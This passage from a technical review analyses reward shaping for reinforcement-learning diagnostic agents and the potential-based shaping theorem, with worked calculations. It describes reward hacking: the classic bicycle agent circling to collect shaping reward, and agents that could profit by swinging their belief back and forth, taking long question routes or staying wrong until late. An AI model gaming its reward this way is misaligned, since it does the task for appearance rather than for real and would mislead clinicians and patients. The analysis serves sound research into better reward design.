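But a "no" can be informative. The chest pain patient's lack of tenderness raised the probability of acute coronary syndrome from 5% to 7%, yet this reward gives the agent no credit for asking about it. He and Chen (2022), in *Scalable Online Disease Diagnosis via Multi-Model-Fused Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such rewards lead an agent to ask about symptoms that often occur together, whether or not they help distinguish diseases. After a patient reports sneezing and a runny nose, the agent can expect another "yes" if it asks about a stuffy nose, but the answer may do little to narrow the diagnosis.

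One of their cases, a 40-day-old baby with pneumonia, shows the difference. The baby was sneezing, coughing and struggling to breathe, and had a runny nose, so the illness was easy to mistake for allergic rhinitis. An earlier system asked mostly about nasal symptoms and made that mistake. He and Chen's agent asked about loose stools, fever, phlegm and vomiting. Only the vomiting was among the baby's recorded symptoms, but the agent correctly diagnosed pneumonia. The researchers chose this single case, and the earlier system did not use reinforcement learning, so the case illustrates the objection but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

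Rewards for findings have survived the objection. CASANDE's ordinary reward of 2 for each positive answer is one example. Li, Shung and Stadie, in *Learning What Matters*, kept the idea but stopped treating all findings alike. Before training, a language model splits each patient's record into single facts, such as a laboratory value or an imaging result, and gives each fact $f$ a weight $w_f$ from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). The agent's score is the weighted share of these facts that it uncovers:

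$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\sum_{f\ \text{found}} w_f}{\sum_{f\ \text{in record}} w_f}, \qquad R = (\alpha\,\mathrm{CR} + \beta)\,\mathrm{acc} + \eta\,\mathrm{CR} - \lambda\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and $t/T$ is the share of the permitted steps that the agent used. The agent earns more for a correct diagnosis that rests on good evidence, and it gets partial credit for good evidence even when the diagnosis is wrong. Normal results can count too, since a normal laboratory value is also a fact in the record.

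Training with this reward raised the accuracy of the language model Kimi-K2.5 from 0.378 to 0.424 on published rare-disease cases, and from 0.568 to 0.613 on old emergency department cases. The test sets contained only 81 and 75 patients, so each gain amounts to fewer than four more correct diagnoses. Li and colleagues also found that the share of highly weighted facts an agent uncovered was the only significant predictor of whether it got a case right, and that the total share of facts was not significant. This result is encouraging, but it follows partly from how the weights were assigned. The model that assigned them was given the diagnosis and gave the top score to findings that come close to naming it. Because the scale measures how far a fact helps to establish the true disease, it may also undervalue tests that exclude a dangerous alternative.

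### Becoming more certain

A designer can give credit for informative negative answers by rewarding what an answer does to the belief. AARLC, one of the systems that the CASANDE team used for comparison, takes this approach. Yuan and Yu (2021), in *Efficient Symptom Inquiring and Diagnosis via Adaptive Alignment of Reinforcement Learning*, measure uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, $H(b) = -\sum_d b(d)\log b(d)$, which is zero when the agent is sure of one disease and highest when all diseases are equally likely. The reward for a question is the fall in entropy as a share of the starting entropy:

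$$r_H = \max\!\left(\frac{H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})}{H(b_0)},\, 0\right)$$

Yuan and Yu add 2.5 times this amount to a more conventional reward for positive findings, short interviews and correct diagnoses. Because the amount cannot fall below zero, the agent loses nothing when its uncertainty rises. They justify this by arguing that entropy should fall steadily as information comes in, so any rise early in training reflects an imperfect classifier.

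But that is true only on average. If the agent's model of the world is correct, the expected entropy after an answer is never higher than the current entropy, but a particular answer can still raise it. All four of the chest pain patient's answers raised it, from 0.96 to 1.26 in total, because the evidence weakened the leading explanation and strengthened the alternatives. An agent that asked those four questions would have earned no entropy reward, although the answers revealed a 28% chance of a dangerous disease.

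The agent can also earn a reward for becoming confident in the wrong disease. About 7% of patients with acute coronary syndrome have a tender chest wall. If this patient were one of them, and the doctor asked about tenderness first, the probability of chest wall syndrome would rise to about 92% and that of acute coronary syndrome would fall to 1%. The agent would earn about 0.6 out of a possible 1.

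The entropy term's contribution is also uncertain. Yuan and Yu report that, on synthetic patients, their system was more accurate than three earlier systems and asked fewer questions, but they also found that changing the balance between the two rewards made no significant difference to final accuracy. Part of the improvement may come from another new feature, a separate stopping threshold for each disease.

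Greater certainty is a safer thing to reward when answers can never mislead. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, trained a small language model to find a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking about its properties. If $C_t$ is the set of numbers still possible, the main reward for a question is the fraction it eliminates:

$$r_t = \frac{|C_t| - |C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

The trained model solved the game about as often as much larger commercial models. In the game, a truthful answer about whether a number is even never eliminates the right number, so narrowing the set of candidates is always progress. Symptoms don't rule out diseases as reliably, so a diagnostic agent that eliminated diseases after each answer would sometimes eliminate the right one.

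He and Chen's solution was to measure uncertainty against the true disease. For a positive answer, their reward is

$$R_{\text{diff}} = \big|\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,b_t) - \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,b_{t+1})\,\big|$$

where $y$ puts all its probability on the true disease $d^*$. Each divergence is then just $-\log b(d^*)$, so the formula measures how much the log-probability of the true disease changed. Because of the absolute value, however, the agent earns as much for moving away from the truth as for moving towards it. The misleading tenderness would still earn a reward, and a larger one than any of the four helpful answers.

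When the answer is "no", the formula calculates how far a "yes" would have moved the belief, multiplies that by the estimated probability of a "yes", and subtracts a small penalty. It does not use the belief after the "no", so the agent gets credit for asking a question that could have mattered, regardless of how the "no" changed the belief.

Their agent outperformed REFUEL on every dataset for which they report results for both. With 200 synthetic diseases, it ranked the correct disease first for 59.0% of patients, compared with 53.8% for REFUEL, but it needed 12.5 questions instead of 8.2. With 500 synthetic rare diseases, it scored 88.4% to REFUEL's 64.3% and asked fewer questions. On a set of dialogues from a Chinese paediatric website that covers just four diseases, the difference was only two percentage points. The two systems also use different networks for asking questions and making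 diagnoses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Moving towards the true disease

If the designer knows the right answer during training, a more direct approach is to reward the agent only when it becomes more confident of that answer. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, call their version ΔBelief-RL. They developed it for the game of Twenty Questions, in which a language model has to guess a secret word. After each reply, the training program measures the probability that the model itself gives to the secret word $y$. The reward for that turn is

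$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max\big(\log b_t(y) - \log b_{t-1}(y),\, 0\big) + r_p$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for winning the game and $r_p$ is a penalty for long games, repeated questions and badly formatted output. The logarithm makes proportional changes count equally, so going from 1% to 2% earns as much as going from 40% to 80%. This suits diagnosis, where early answers may leave the right disease unlikely but much less unlikely than before.

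The table applies four of these rewards to the chest pain patient, assuming the patient really has acute coronary syndrome. The last row replaces the first answer with the misleading one. The figures exclude weights and penalties.

| Answer | Probability of coronary syndrome | New symptom found | Fall in entropy | He and Chen's reward | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest wall not tender | 5% → 7% | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
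| Sweating | 7% → 9% | Yes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pain spreads to the right arm | 9% → 24% | Yes | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pain feels oppressive | 24% → 28% | Yes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *Instead of the first answer:* chest wall tender | 5% → 1% | Yes | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |

Only the last column, which rewards progress towards the truth, gives credit for all four helpful answers and none for the misleading one. But this kind of reward gives an agent little reason to rule out rare emergencies, unless the designer adds something like CASANDE's severity term. Suppose the patient has chest wall syndrome, and a test completely rules out the coronary syndrome at the start. The probability of chest wall syndrome rises from 67% to about 71%, which earns 0.05. A doctor would consider that test one of the most valuable available, but it barely changes the probability of the true disease because the dangerous one was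 already unlikely.

In Twenty Questions, the larger of two small models guessed 13.3% of the test words before reinforcement learning, 24.4% after training with a standard method that rewards whole games, and 33.7% after training with ΔBelief-RL. The model trained with ΔBelief-RL also repeated itself less and did better on games it had not trained on, such as solving a murder mystery. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because ΔBelief-RL also assigns credit turn by turn, while the standard method gives every turn in a game the same credit.

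A weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 on the extra reward worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. Keeping negative values instead of setting them to zero also made training worse, because large ones swamped the reward for winning. It is less clear why the method works. Auzina and colleagues expected it to make beliefs converge on the answer faster, but they saw this only in the larger model. The smaller model's success rate still rose, from 16.5% with the standard method to 24.8%.

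Twenty Questions has one right answer, and the reward for each question depends on the agent's own probabilities. Both features fit medicine poorly, because a patient may have two diseases and a model's confidence may be badly wrong. Auzina and colleagues warn that the method may not suit tasks with several acceptable answers.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, apply the same quantity to hospital records. They first train one language model to diagnose patients from complete records and then freeze it, so that its probabilities cannot shift while a second model learns to choose tests. The records already contain the results, so the program can calculate the gain $G(a)$ in the log-probability of the true disease for every available test $a$, including those that the agent would not have picked.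 It then turns the gains into target probabilities:

$$q(a) = \frac{e^{G(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{G(a')/\tau}}$$

The second model learns to match these targets directly, so it uses the gain to learn which test to choose instead of being rewarded for a choice it has already made. Shen and colleagues report better accuracy with fewer tests than comparable step-by-step methods. Their data come from 2,400 real hospital patients, but all of them have one of four abdominal diseases, and the agent can only choose tests that a doctor had already ordered.

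Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, use the gain to train a model that searches medical literature. The model receives a complete description of a patient, makes up to three searches, and summarises what it finds before giving a diagnosis. As in Shen and colleagues' method, a frozen model supplies the probabilities. Let $g_k$ be the change in the log-probability of the right diagnosis when the documents from search $k$ replace those from the previous search. The search reward is

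$$R_{\text{doc}} = \frac{w_d}{N}\sum_{k=2}^{N} \max\big(\tanh(\alpha_d\,(g_k - g_{k-1})),\, 0\big)$$

for a case with $N$ searches, provided that the first search helped. A second reward goes to summaries whose own gain is at or above the median of the positive gains in the training batch.

The search formula contains a difference of differences, so it rewards a search for raising the log-probability by more than the previous search did. Three searches that each raise it by 1 earn nothing, while gains of 0.1, 0.9 and 2, which also add up to 3, earn a reward. This favors improving slowly at first and quickly later, which has little to do with searching well.

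A model with 7 billion parameters gave exactly correct diagnoses for 60.8% of new cases from the dataset used for training, compared with 55.4% for a search model rewarded only for its final answer. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, both models scored 11.0%. The gains on two other outside datasets were between one and four points.

### A reward for tests that don't make the diagnosis worse

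The written diagnoses in *MedAction* come without reliable probabilities, so Hsu and colleagues needed another way to measure progress. They started with the overlap between the tests the agent ordered, $A$, and those documented in the case report, $M$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

Overlap between the agent's tests and those in the published report is easy to calculate, but using it as a reward encourages the agent to reproduce the report. Published reports include redundant tests and tests ordered to manage a disease that doctors had already identified, and they leave out many sensible ones. Overlap is also a poor measure of diagnostic skill. Among the models that Hsu and colleagues compared, GPT-5.4 had by far the best diagnostic accuracy, but several others matched the reports' tests about as well or better.

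They therefore gave credit only for documented tests that passed a further check, which works as follows:

1. The agent orders a test, reads the result and states its best current diagnosis.
2. A program matches this diagnosis and the true one to entries in PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph, and counts the fewest links that connect them. If the agent has the right disease, the count is 0.
3. If the count is the same as before the test or lower, the test goes into a set of accepted tests, $\tilde{A}$. If the count has risen, the test does not.
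4. At the end of the case, the program calculates the overlap again, with only accepted tests in the numerator.

$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{|\tilde{A} \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

Suppose a report documents ten tests. The agent orders four of them and one that the report does not mention, so the denominator is 11 different tests. The plain overlap is 4/11, or 0.36. If one of the four documented tests led the agent to a worse diagnosis, the new reward is 3/11, or 0.27. The undocumented test carries no explicit penalty, but it lowers the reward from 0.30 to 0.27 by enlarging the denominator.

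A stricter rule would accept only tests that bring the diagnosis closer to the truth. Hsu and colleagues rejected it because an agent that diagnosed the right disease from the start would earn nothing for its tests, and because an agent that did not might keep changing its diagnosis to earn more credit.

The full reward for a case is

$$R = R_{\text{diag}} + \min(R_{\text{test}},\, 0.4) - 0.02\,P_{\text{rep}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

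where $R_{\text{diag}}$ is 1 for a correct diagnosis, $P_{\text{rep}}$ measures how far the agent repeated tests under different names, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards output that the program can read.

Hsu and colleagues trained the same model with three versions of the test reward. They tested it on MedR-Bench, an existing collection of clinical cases, and on 300 difficult rare-disease cases of their own. The last three columns show what happened to the agent's leading diagnosis after each test late in training. The "unchanged" figures are calculated from the other two columns.

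| Test reward | Accuracy, MedR-Bench | Accuracy, rare diseases | Closer to the truth | Unchanged distance | Further from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Plain overlap | 0.75 | 0.73 | 34.7% | 50.1% | 15.2% |
| Overlap with the check | 0.77 | 0.73 | 35.1% | 60.3% | 4.6% |

Most of the accuracy improvement came from having any test reward. The check's small gain on MedR-Bench is within the standard deviation of 0.024 across three runs.

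The check changed the agent's behaviour, though perhaps less impressively than the table's last column suggests. The share of tests that brought the diagnosis closer to the truth hardly changed. Harmful changes of mind were replaced almost entirely by tests that left the diagnosis no closer to the truth and no further from it. The agent may have become better at resisting misleading results, but it may also have become more reluctant to change its diagnosis, which is a safe way to pass the check. Hsu and colleagues take the large share of these neutral tests as a sign that the agent still has trouble interpreting test results.

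Links in a knowledge graph are also a rough measure of medical distance. Two diseases can be close in the graph because they affect the same organ, yet need opposite treatments. All of these results come from replayed case reports, not from clinics.

### Ranking diseases and choosing when to commit

Some rewards depend on how or when an agent presents its conclusions. Hua and colleagues prove that their list reward has two properties for every value of $\tau$, a setting they raise once test results arrive. If two equally long lists both contain the true disease, the one that ranks it higher earns more, and if both lists rank it in the same position, the shorter one earns more.

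They describe the early setting as encouraging a broad differential, but it is also the stricter one about order. With a list of three diseases, the rewards are:

| Position of the true disease | Before test results | After test results |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A doctor who is keeping several possibilities open cares more that the right disease is on the list than that it comes first. The early setting instead puts more weight on ranking it first. An agent that ranks the right disease third gets less than half as much credit before the test results as it would for the same list afterwards.

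Hua and colleagues report that their model, with 7 billion parameters, included the right disease in its initial list more often than much larger models did. After the test results, its accuracy was comparable to that of the larger models. They evaluated the models on 110 English and 276 Chinese pathology cases. Only 287 of the 959 training cases had real test results. For the others, a language model that knew the true diagnosis helped generate the results, so the agent learned partly from evidence written to fit the answer.

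*DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) addresses the timing of a diagnosis. Its agent listens to a conversation, such as one between paramedics and a patient, but doesn't question the patient itself. At regular intervals, it either names a disease or defers. It continues to do this after its first diagnosis and can change its answer.

To reward good timing, the designers need to know when a diagnosis becomes possible, which no dataset records. They estimate this by training a model to diagnose from whole conversations, then showing it longer and longer openings. The estimate, $t^*$, is the earliest point from which the model's sampled diagnoses stay reliably correct until the end. It must also come after $t^e$, the end of the early part of the conversation, which covers topics such as introductions and the main complaint and where a correct answer would probably be a lucky guess.

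If the agent first names a disease at $t^c$ in a conversation with $T$ intervals, its reward for timeliness is

$$R_{\text{time}} = \begin{cases} -P & \text{if } t^c \le t^e \\[2pt] -\alpha_1\,\dfrac{t^c - t^e}{t^* - t^e} & \text{if correct and } t^e < t^c \le t^* \\[6pt] -\alpha_1 - \alpha_2\,\dfrac{t^c - t^*}{T - t^*} & \text{if correct and } t^c > t^* \\[6pt] 0 & \text{if wrong and } t^c > t^e \end{cases}$$

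An agent that never commits gets the largest delay penalty. On this term alone, a wrong diagnosis after the early zone scores better than a correct one, because only the correct one is penalized for delay. Ge and colleagues set the term to zero for wrong diagnoses so that an early wrong guess would have no advantage over a later one. They rely on a separate accuracy reward to make correct diagnoses worthwhile. This reward is positive if the first diagnosis is correct, negative if the agent never commits, and most negative if the first diagnosis is wrong.

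The remaining term is for stability:

$$R_{\text{stab}} = \frac{1}{T - t^c + 1}\sum_{t=t^c}^{T}\big(2\cdot\mathbb{1}[a_t = y] - 1\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's output at interval $t$ and $y$ is the true disease. From its first diagnosis onwards, the agent scores 1 for each correct output and −1 for each wrong diagnosis or return to deferring. Suppose it commits with five intervals left, gets the first one wrong, and is right for the other four. Its average is 0.6. If it had stuck to the wrong disease, the average would have been −1. Despite its name, the term encourages an agent to correct its mistakes.

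This timetable is more sensible than CASANDE's because $t^*$ depends on what people have said in the conversation, not just on the number of turns. But $t^*$ marks when a model trained on known answers can predict reliably, which may differ from when a doctor would have enough evidence to act.

Ge and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 4,411 synthetic emergency conversations and tested it on 60 transcribed simulations. Its first diagnosis was correct in 76.7% of them, the best result among the methods that involved additional training. After committing to a diagnosis, it failed to give the right disease at 16.4% of intervals, a lower error rate than any other method, including large commercial models that received only instructions. On a smaller dataset of medical history-taking examinations, with 162 conversations for training and 69 for testing, its first diagnosis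 was correct in 51.2% of the test conversations. Its error rate after committing was again the lowest, at 48.3% of intervals.

### The designs compared

Most of the newer rewards require the true diagnosis, so they can be calculated only for patients whose diagnosis is already known. Agents trained with the other rewards could in principle keep learning from undiagnosed patients, but those rewards cannot distinguish growing confidence in the right disease from growing confidence in the wrong one. The table covers only the reward that each design adds. Most of the designs also reward a correct final diagnosis.

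| Design | What earns the added reward | True diagnosis needed? | Habit it is meant to induce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASANDE, exploration | Large changes in belief, early on | No | Considering several diseases first |
| CASANDE, confirmation | Getting closer to the reference differential, later on | Yes, as a reference differential | Strengthening the differential that has emerged |
| REFUEL (Peng and colleagues) | Each symptom the patient turns out to have | No | Finding the patient's symptoms quickly |
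| Li and colleagues | Uncovering facts, weighted by importance | Yes, to set the weights | Looking for decisive evidence |
| AARLC (Yuan and Yu) | A fall in the entropy of the belief | No | Asking questions that reduce uncertainty |
| ECHO (Nath and colleagues) | The share of candidates an answer eliminates | No | Choosing questions in light of what is still possible (not a medical task) |
| He and Chen | A change in the probability of the true disease, in either direction | Yes | Asking questions that tell similar diseases apart |
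| ΔBelief-RL (Auzina and colleagues) | A rise in the log-probability of the right answer | Yes | Asking useful questions (not a medical task) |
| Shen and colleagues | No reward; the model learns to prefer tests that raise the log-probability of the true disease | Yes | Ordering informative tests and stopping sooner |
| C-MIG (Miao and colleagues) | Searches and summaries that make the true diagnosis more probable | Yes | Gathering evidence, then extracting what matters |
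| MedAction (Hsu and colleagues) | Documented tests after which the diagnosis is no further from the truth | Yes | Ordering useful tests and interpreting them correctly |
| Hua and colleagues | A high position for the true disease on a short list | Yes | Putting likely diseases first and narrowing the list |
| DoC (Ge and colleagues) | A prompt and correct first diagnosis that stays correct | Yes | Waiting for enough evidence, then committing |

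## When an added reward changes the best policy

A reward meant only to encourage progress can change which policy is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and gave it an extra reward for getting closer to a goal. As Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent rode in circles to collect the extra reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. A diagnostic agent would do much the same if it could earn rewards by moving its belief away from the right disease and back again. Whether this is possible depends on the reward formula, and one family of formulas always prevents it.

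### Rewards that cancel out

The family comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential works a little like height on a walk. Whatever the agent gains by climbing, it loses again on the way down.

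*Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting data for machine learning that relies on the theorem, restates its two halves:

- If $F$ has this form for some potential, every policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it.
- If $F$ does not have this form for any potential, there is some environment with some main reward in which no policy that is best with the added reward is best without it.

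The proof of the first half is short. Suppose a consultation passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the two end terms are left. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. In a task that does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence because it has not acted yet. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

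For the chest pain patient, suppose the potential is the probability of acute coronary syndrome. The four answers raise it from 5% to 28%. Without discounting, the added rewards total 0.23 regardless of the order in which the doctor asks the questions, even though the probabilities along the way differ.

The second half of the theorem concerns added rewards that depend on the route. Suppose a longer route between the same two states earns 0.3 more in added rewards than a shorter one. In any environment where the shorter route is better by less than 0.3 under the original reward, the added rewards make the longer route the better choice. The theorem only establishes that such an environment exists, so a route-dependent reward may be harmless in a particular task, and the designer has to work out whether it is.

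### Beliefs, and potentials that change

A diagnostic agent never sees the disease, so its potential usually has to be a function of its belief. The theorem still applies, because a correct belief can serve as the state. Bahrpeyma describes a broader version by Lidayan and colleagues, in which the potential depends on the whole interaction history. That would suit a language model whose belief exists only as text. But the agent must not control the starting potential. If the model writes its own first differential and the potential is calculated from it, the model can gain reward by making that first differential poor.

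The potential can also change over time. Earlier researchers had seen agents settle on good policies while their potentials were still changing, although a common view was that the potential had to settle first. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) explained this in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. They let the potential depend on the time $t$ at which the agent reaches a state:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

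The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s',t')$ when it arrives in $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s',t')$ when it leaves. These terms cancel even if the potential changes at random, because both use its value at the time of arrival. They would not cancel if the designer used a newer value for the departure.

For a diagnostic agent, time can mean the turn number or progress through training. The turn number, which restarts with each patient, is simple to handle because it can be part of the state. But the classifier that produces CASANDE's beliefs learns alongside the questioning branch, so the same answers lead to different beliefs early and late in training. Bahrpeyma warns that when a potential depends on the learner itself, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged problem that includes the learner's internal state, not for the original task.

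CASANDE learns from old steps stored in a memory and, judging by its training formula, adds the shaping terms when it draws those steps. A potential-based term keeps its form, according to Bahrpeyma, if the current classifier supplies both beliefs in a step, although the agent's problem then changes slightly as the classifier improves. Combining an old belief with a new one would stop the terms from cancelling.

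Researchers can easily misjudge whether an added reward will change the best policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any added reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the method can change the best policy. Behboudian's group proposed shrinking the added reward to zero by the end of training. CASANDE instead reduces its exploration reward during each consultation but keeps it throughout training.

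### What the theorem leaves open

Two agents with the same best policy may learn it in different ways. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how valuable each state is. How quickly the agent learns depends on how good those estimates are. Wiewiora proved the equivalence for simple learners that store a separate value for every state and action, and it holds only if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it fails when the potential changes over time, because initial estimates cannot account for later changes.

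Real training also stops before every difference has disappeared. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential, which in theory doesn't affect the best policy, noticeably changed how well shaping worked in neural networks.

The proof also assumes that the agent learns from the sum of its rewards. In the ΔBelief-RL method of Auzina and colleagues, each turn gets credit for the final result and for its own change in belief, but not for later changes in belief. If an early question raises the probability of the right answer and a later one lowers it, the drop doesn't reduce the early question's credit. A potential-based reward could change behaviour under this training method because the terms that should cancel are never added together.

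A reward based on changes in a potential can alter the best policy if the potential isn't zero when the consultation ends. Suppose the potential rises by 0.1 for every symptom found, and each question carries a penalty of 0.02. The agent asks a patient with a runny nose about a stuffy nose and gets the expected "yes". If the potential drops to zero when the agent names a disease, the agent loses the 0.1 it gained and the question leaves it 0.02 worse off. If the potential doesn't drop, the agent has a net gain of 0.08, so its best policy is to ask every such question it can before it finishes. Bahrpeyma reports a proof by Grześ that a wrongly set final potential changes the policy the agent ends up with, and adds that a potential learned during training will not necessarily be zero at the end unless the designer forces it to be.

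### Changing the best policy on purpose

Designers of clinician-like rewards want the agent to behave differently, so breaking the conditions of the theorem is not a fault in itself. But they then have to work out what the new best policy is and whether it is the one they wanted.

A designer could deliberately leave the final potential in place. The agent then earns a reward for the state it reaches, regardless of the route. If the potential is the log-probability of the true disease, for example, the total added reward depends on the probability the agent finally assigns to that disease. The resulting change in the best policy is easy to predict.

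Several diagnostic rewards lose this property because they reward gains without penalizing losses. Suppose an agent gives the right disease a probability of 61%, lowers it to 14% after a misleading answer, and then raises it back to 61%. The log-probability falls by 1.5 and then rises by 1.5, so the changes sum to zero. Auzina and colleagues set negative changes to zero, so their agent would earn 1.5, or 0.15 after multiplying by the weight of 0.1. He and Chen's reward uses the absolute value of the change, so two positive answers that moved the probability this way would earn 3.0.

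Auzina and colleagues found that ignoring losses helped in training. An agent can't choose to receive a misleading answer, but it can learn to prefer questions whose answers tend to move its belief back and forth.

The calculations in the rest of this section apply the published reward formulas to small invented cases. They are not results from the papers that proposed the rewards. They show what an agent would gain from a certain behaviour, but they are not evidence that any trained agent behaves that way.

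### Four small steps or one large one

CASANDE's exploration reward depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the beliefs before and after an answer. Suppose 16 diseases are equally likely. One available question would identify the disease immediately. Alternatively, the agent can ask a series of questions that each eliminate half of the remaining diseases. If an answer leaves a fraction $r$ of the diseases, the divergence is

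$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\left[r\log\frac{2r}{1+r} + (1-r)\log 2 + \log\frac{2}{1+r}\right]$$

For the decisive question, $r$ is 1/16 and the divergence is 0.574. Each halving earns 0.216, so four of them earn 0.863 for reaching the same conclusion. Three halvings earn 0.647, so the agent gets more reward for narrowing the diagnosis to two diseases in stages than for identifying the disease with one question.

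This happens because the divergence from a single answer can never exceed 0.693, however many diseases there are to choose from. The decisive answer comes close to that limit, but the total from a series of smaller answers is not capped.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) found the same problem with other rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They compared four rewards for changes in belief in an example with 16 equally likely worlds, where each world is a combination of four yes-or-no facts. The agent can either learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If $q$ is the belief before an observation and $p$ the belief after it, the four rewards are:

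- Information: $\sum p \log_2 (p/q)$
- Brier: $\sum (p-q)^2$
- Hellinger: $\sum (\sqrt p - \sqrt q)^2$
- Absolute: $\sum |p-q|$

The table gives the totals without discounting. The last row adds the divergence that CASANDE uses, which was not among the four.

| Reward | All four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time | All four facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
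| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 | 2.34 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.574 | 0.647 | 0.863 |

The best policy learns everything with Information or Brier, but with Hellinger or Absolute it takes the three facts and never learns the fourth. Viteri and colleagues proved that this preference holds without discounting and for every discount factor from 0.9 up to 1.

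Information and Brier do better because they effectively reward the agent for its final belief. The expected Information reward for an answer equals the expected fall in entropy, and the expected Brier reward equals the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities. When these changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the start and the end. Viteri and colleagues proved a general version for any finite set of possible worlds that all start with nonzero probability. If the expected total reward equals the expected change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the belief, a policy that gathers strictly more evidence always scores higher. (A function is strictly convex if the average of its values at two different beliefs is higher than its value at their average.) The result applies to undiscounted totals and correctly calculated beliefs.

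Rewarding changes in belief does have an advantage over rewarding surprise. In another of their examples, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day. The agent can find out at the start whether it ever will, or it can play with a display that shows random digits and colours. Rewards for surprising observations make the display the better choice because its output is hard to predict, even though it doesn't change a correct belief about the machine. With any of the four belief-change rewards and any discount factor below 1, the best policy is to ask about the alarm.

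CASANDE also penalizes its agent 0.5 for each question and reduces the exploration weight with each turn. The next table applies these and the other published settings. The last row also subtracts the cross-entropy of the final belief, as the classification reward does. It assumes the reference differential contains only the true disease and no severe diseases are involved.

| Running total | One decisive question | Three halvings | Four halvings |
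|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration reward | 6.77 | 7.30 | 9.31 |
| After question penalties | 6.27 | 5.81 | 7.34 |
| After final cross-entropy | 6.27 | 5.14 | 7.34 |

The penalties remove the agent's preference for learning less, but not its preference for the longer route. Asking four questions instead of one would lower the agent's total reward by 1.47 without the exploration reward, but raises it by 1.07 with that reward included. The longer route earns more for any multiplier above about 7, and the lowest multiplier in the published comparison was 8.

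The ordinary reward of 2 for each positive finding strengthens the incentive to ask more questions. If half of all answers are positive, each question adds 1 on average. The totals become about 7.3 for the decisive question, 8.1 for three halvings and 11.3 for four. If the decisive question and three halvings were the only options, the agent would again prefer three halvings.

This is partly what Fansi Tchango and colleagues wanted, since repeated halving keeps more diseases under consideration for longer. But a doctor would ask a safe, quick question if it would settle the diagnosis. The trained agent asked roughly 1.7 more questions with the exploration reward than without it. That fits the calculation but doesn't show that the agent was avoiding decisive questions.

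### Being wrong until it pays to be right

CASANDE's confirmation reward resembles a potential-based one, with the negative cross-entropy as the potential. If its weight stayed at 1, the rewards for a consultation would add up to

$$\mathrm{CE}(b_0,y) - \gamma^T\,\mathrm{CE}(b_T,y)$$

The total added reward differs between policies because the added reward switches off at the last step and the final potential never returns to zero. But the effect would be mild. The classification reward already subtracts the final cross-entropy, so the added reward would penalize it a second time, giving the agent more reason to finish with a good differential.

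The rising weight does more damage. CASANDE multiplies the whole difference by the weight $w_t$ for the current turn. Collecting the terms for each belief gives

$$w_0\,\mathrm{CE}(b_0,y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})\,\mathrm{CE}(b_t,y) - \gamma^T w_{T-1}\,\mathrm{CE}(b_T,y)$$

Because the weight rises each turn, every intermediate term is positive. The agent therefore receives more reward the further its belief is from the reference differential during the interview, provided that its belief gets close by the end. The effect is strongest around turn 11, when each unit of cross-entropy adds about 0.2 to the reward.

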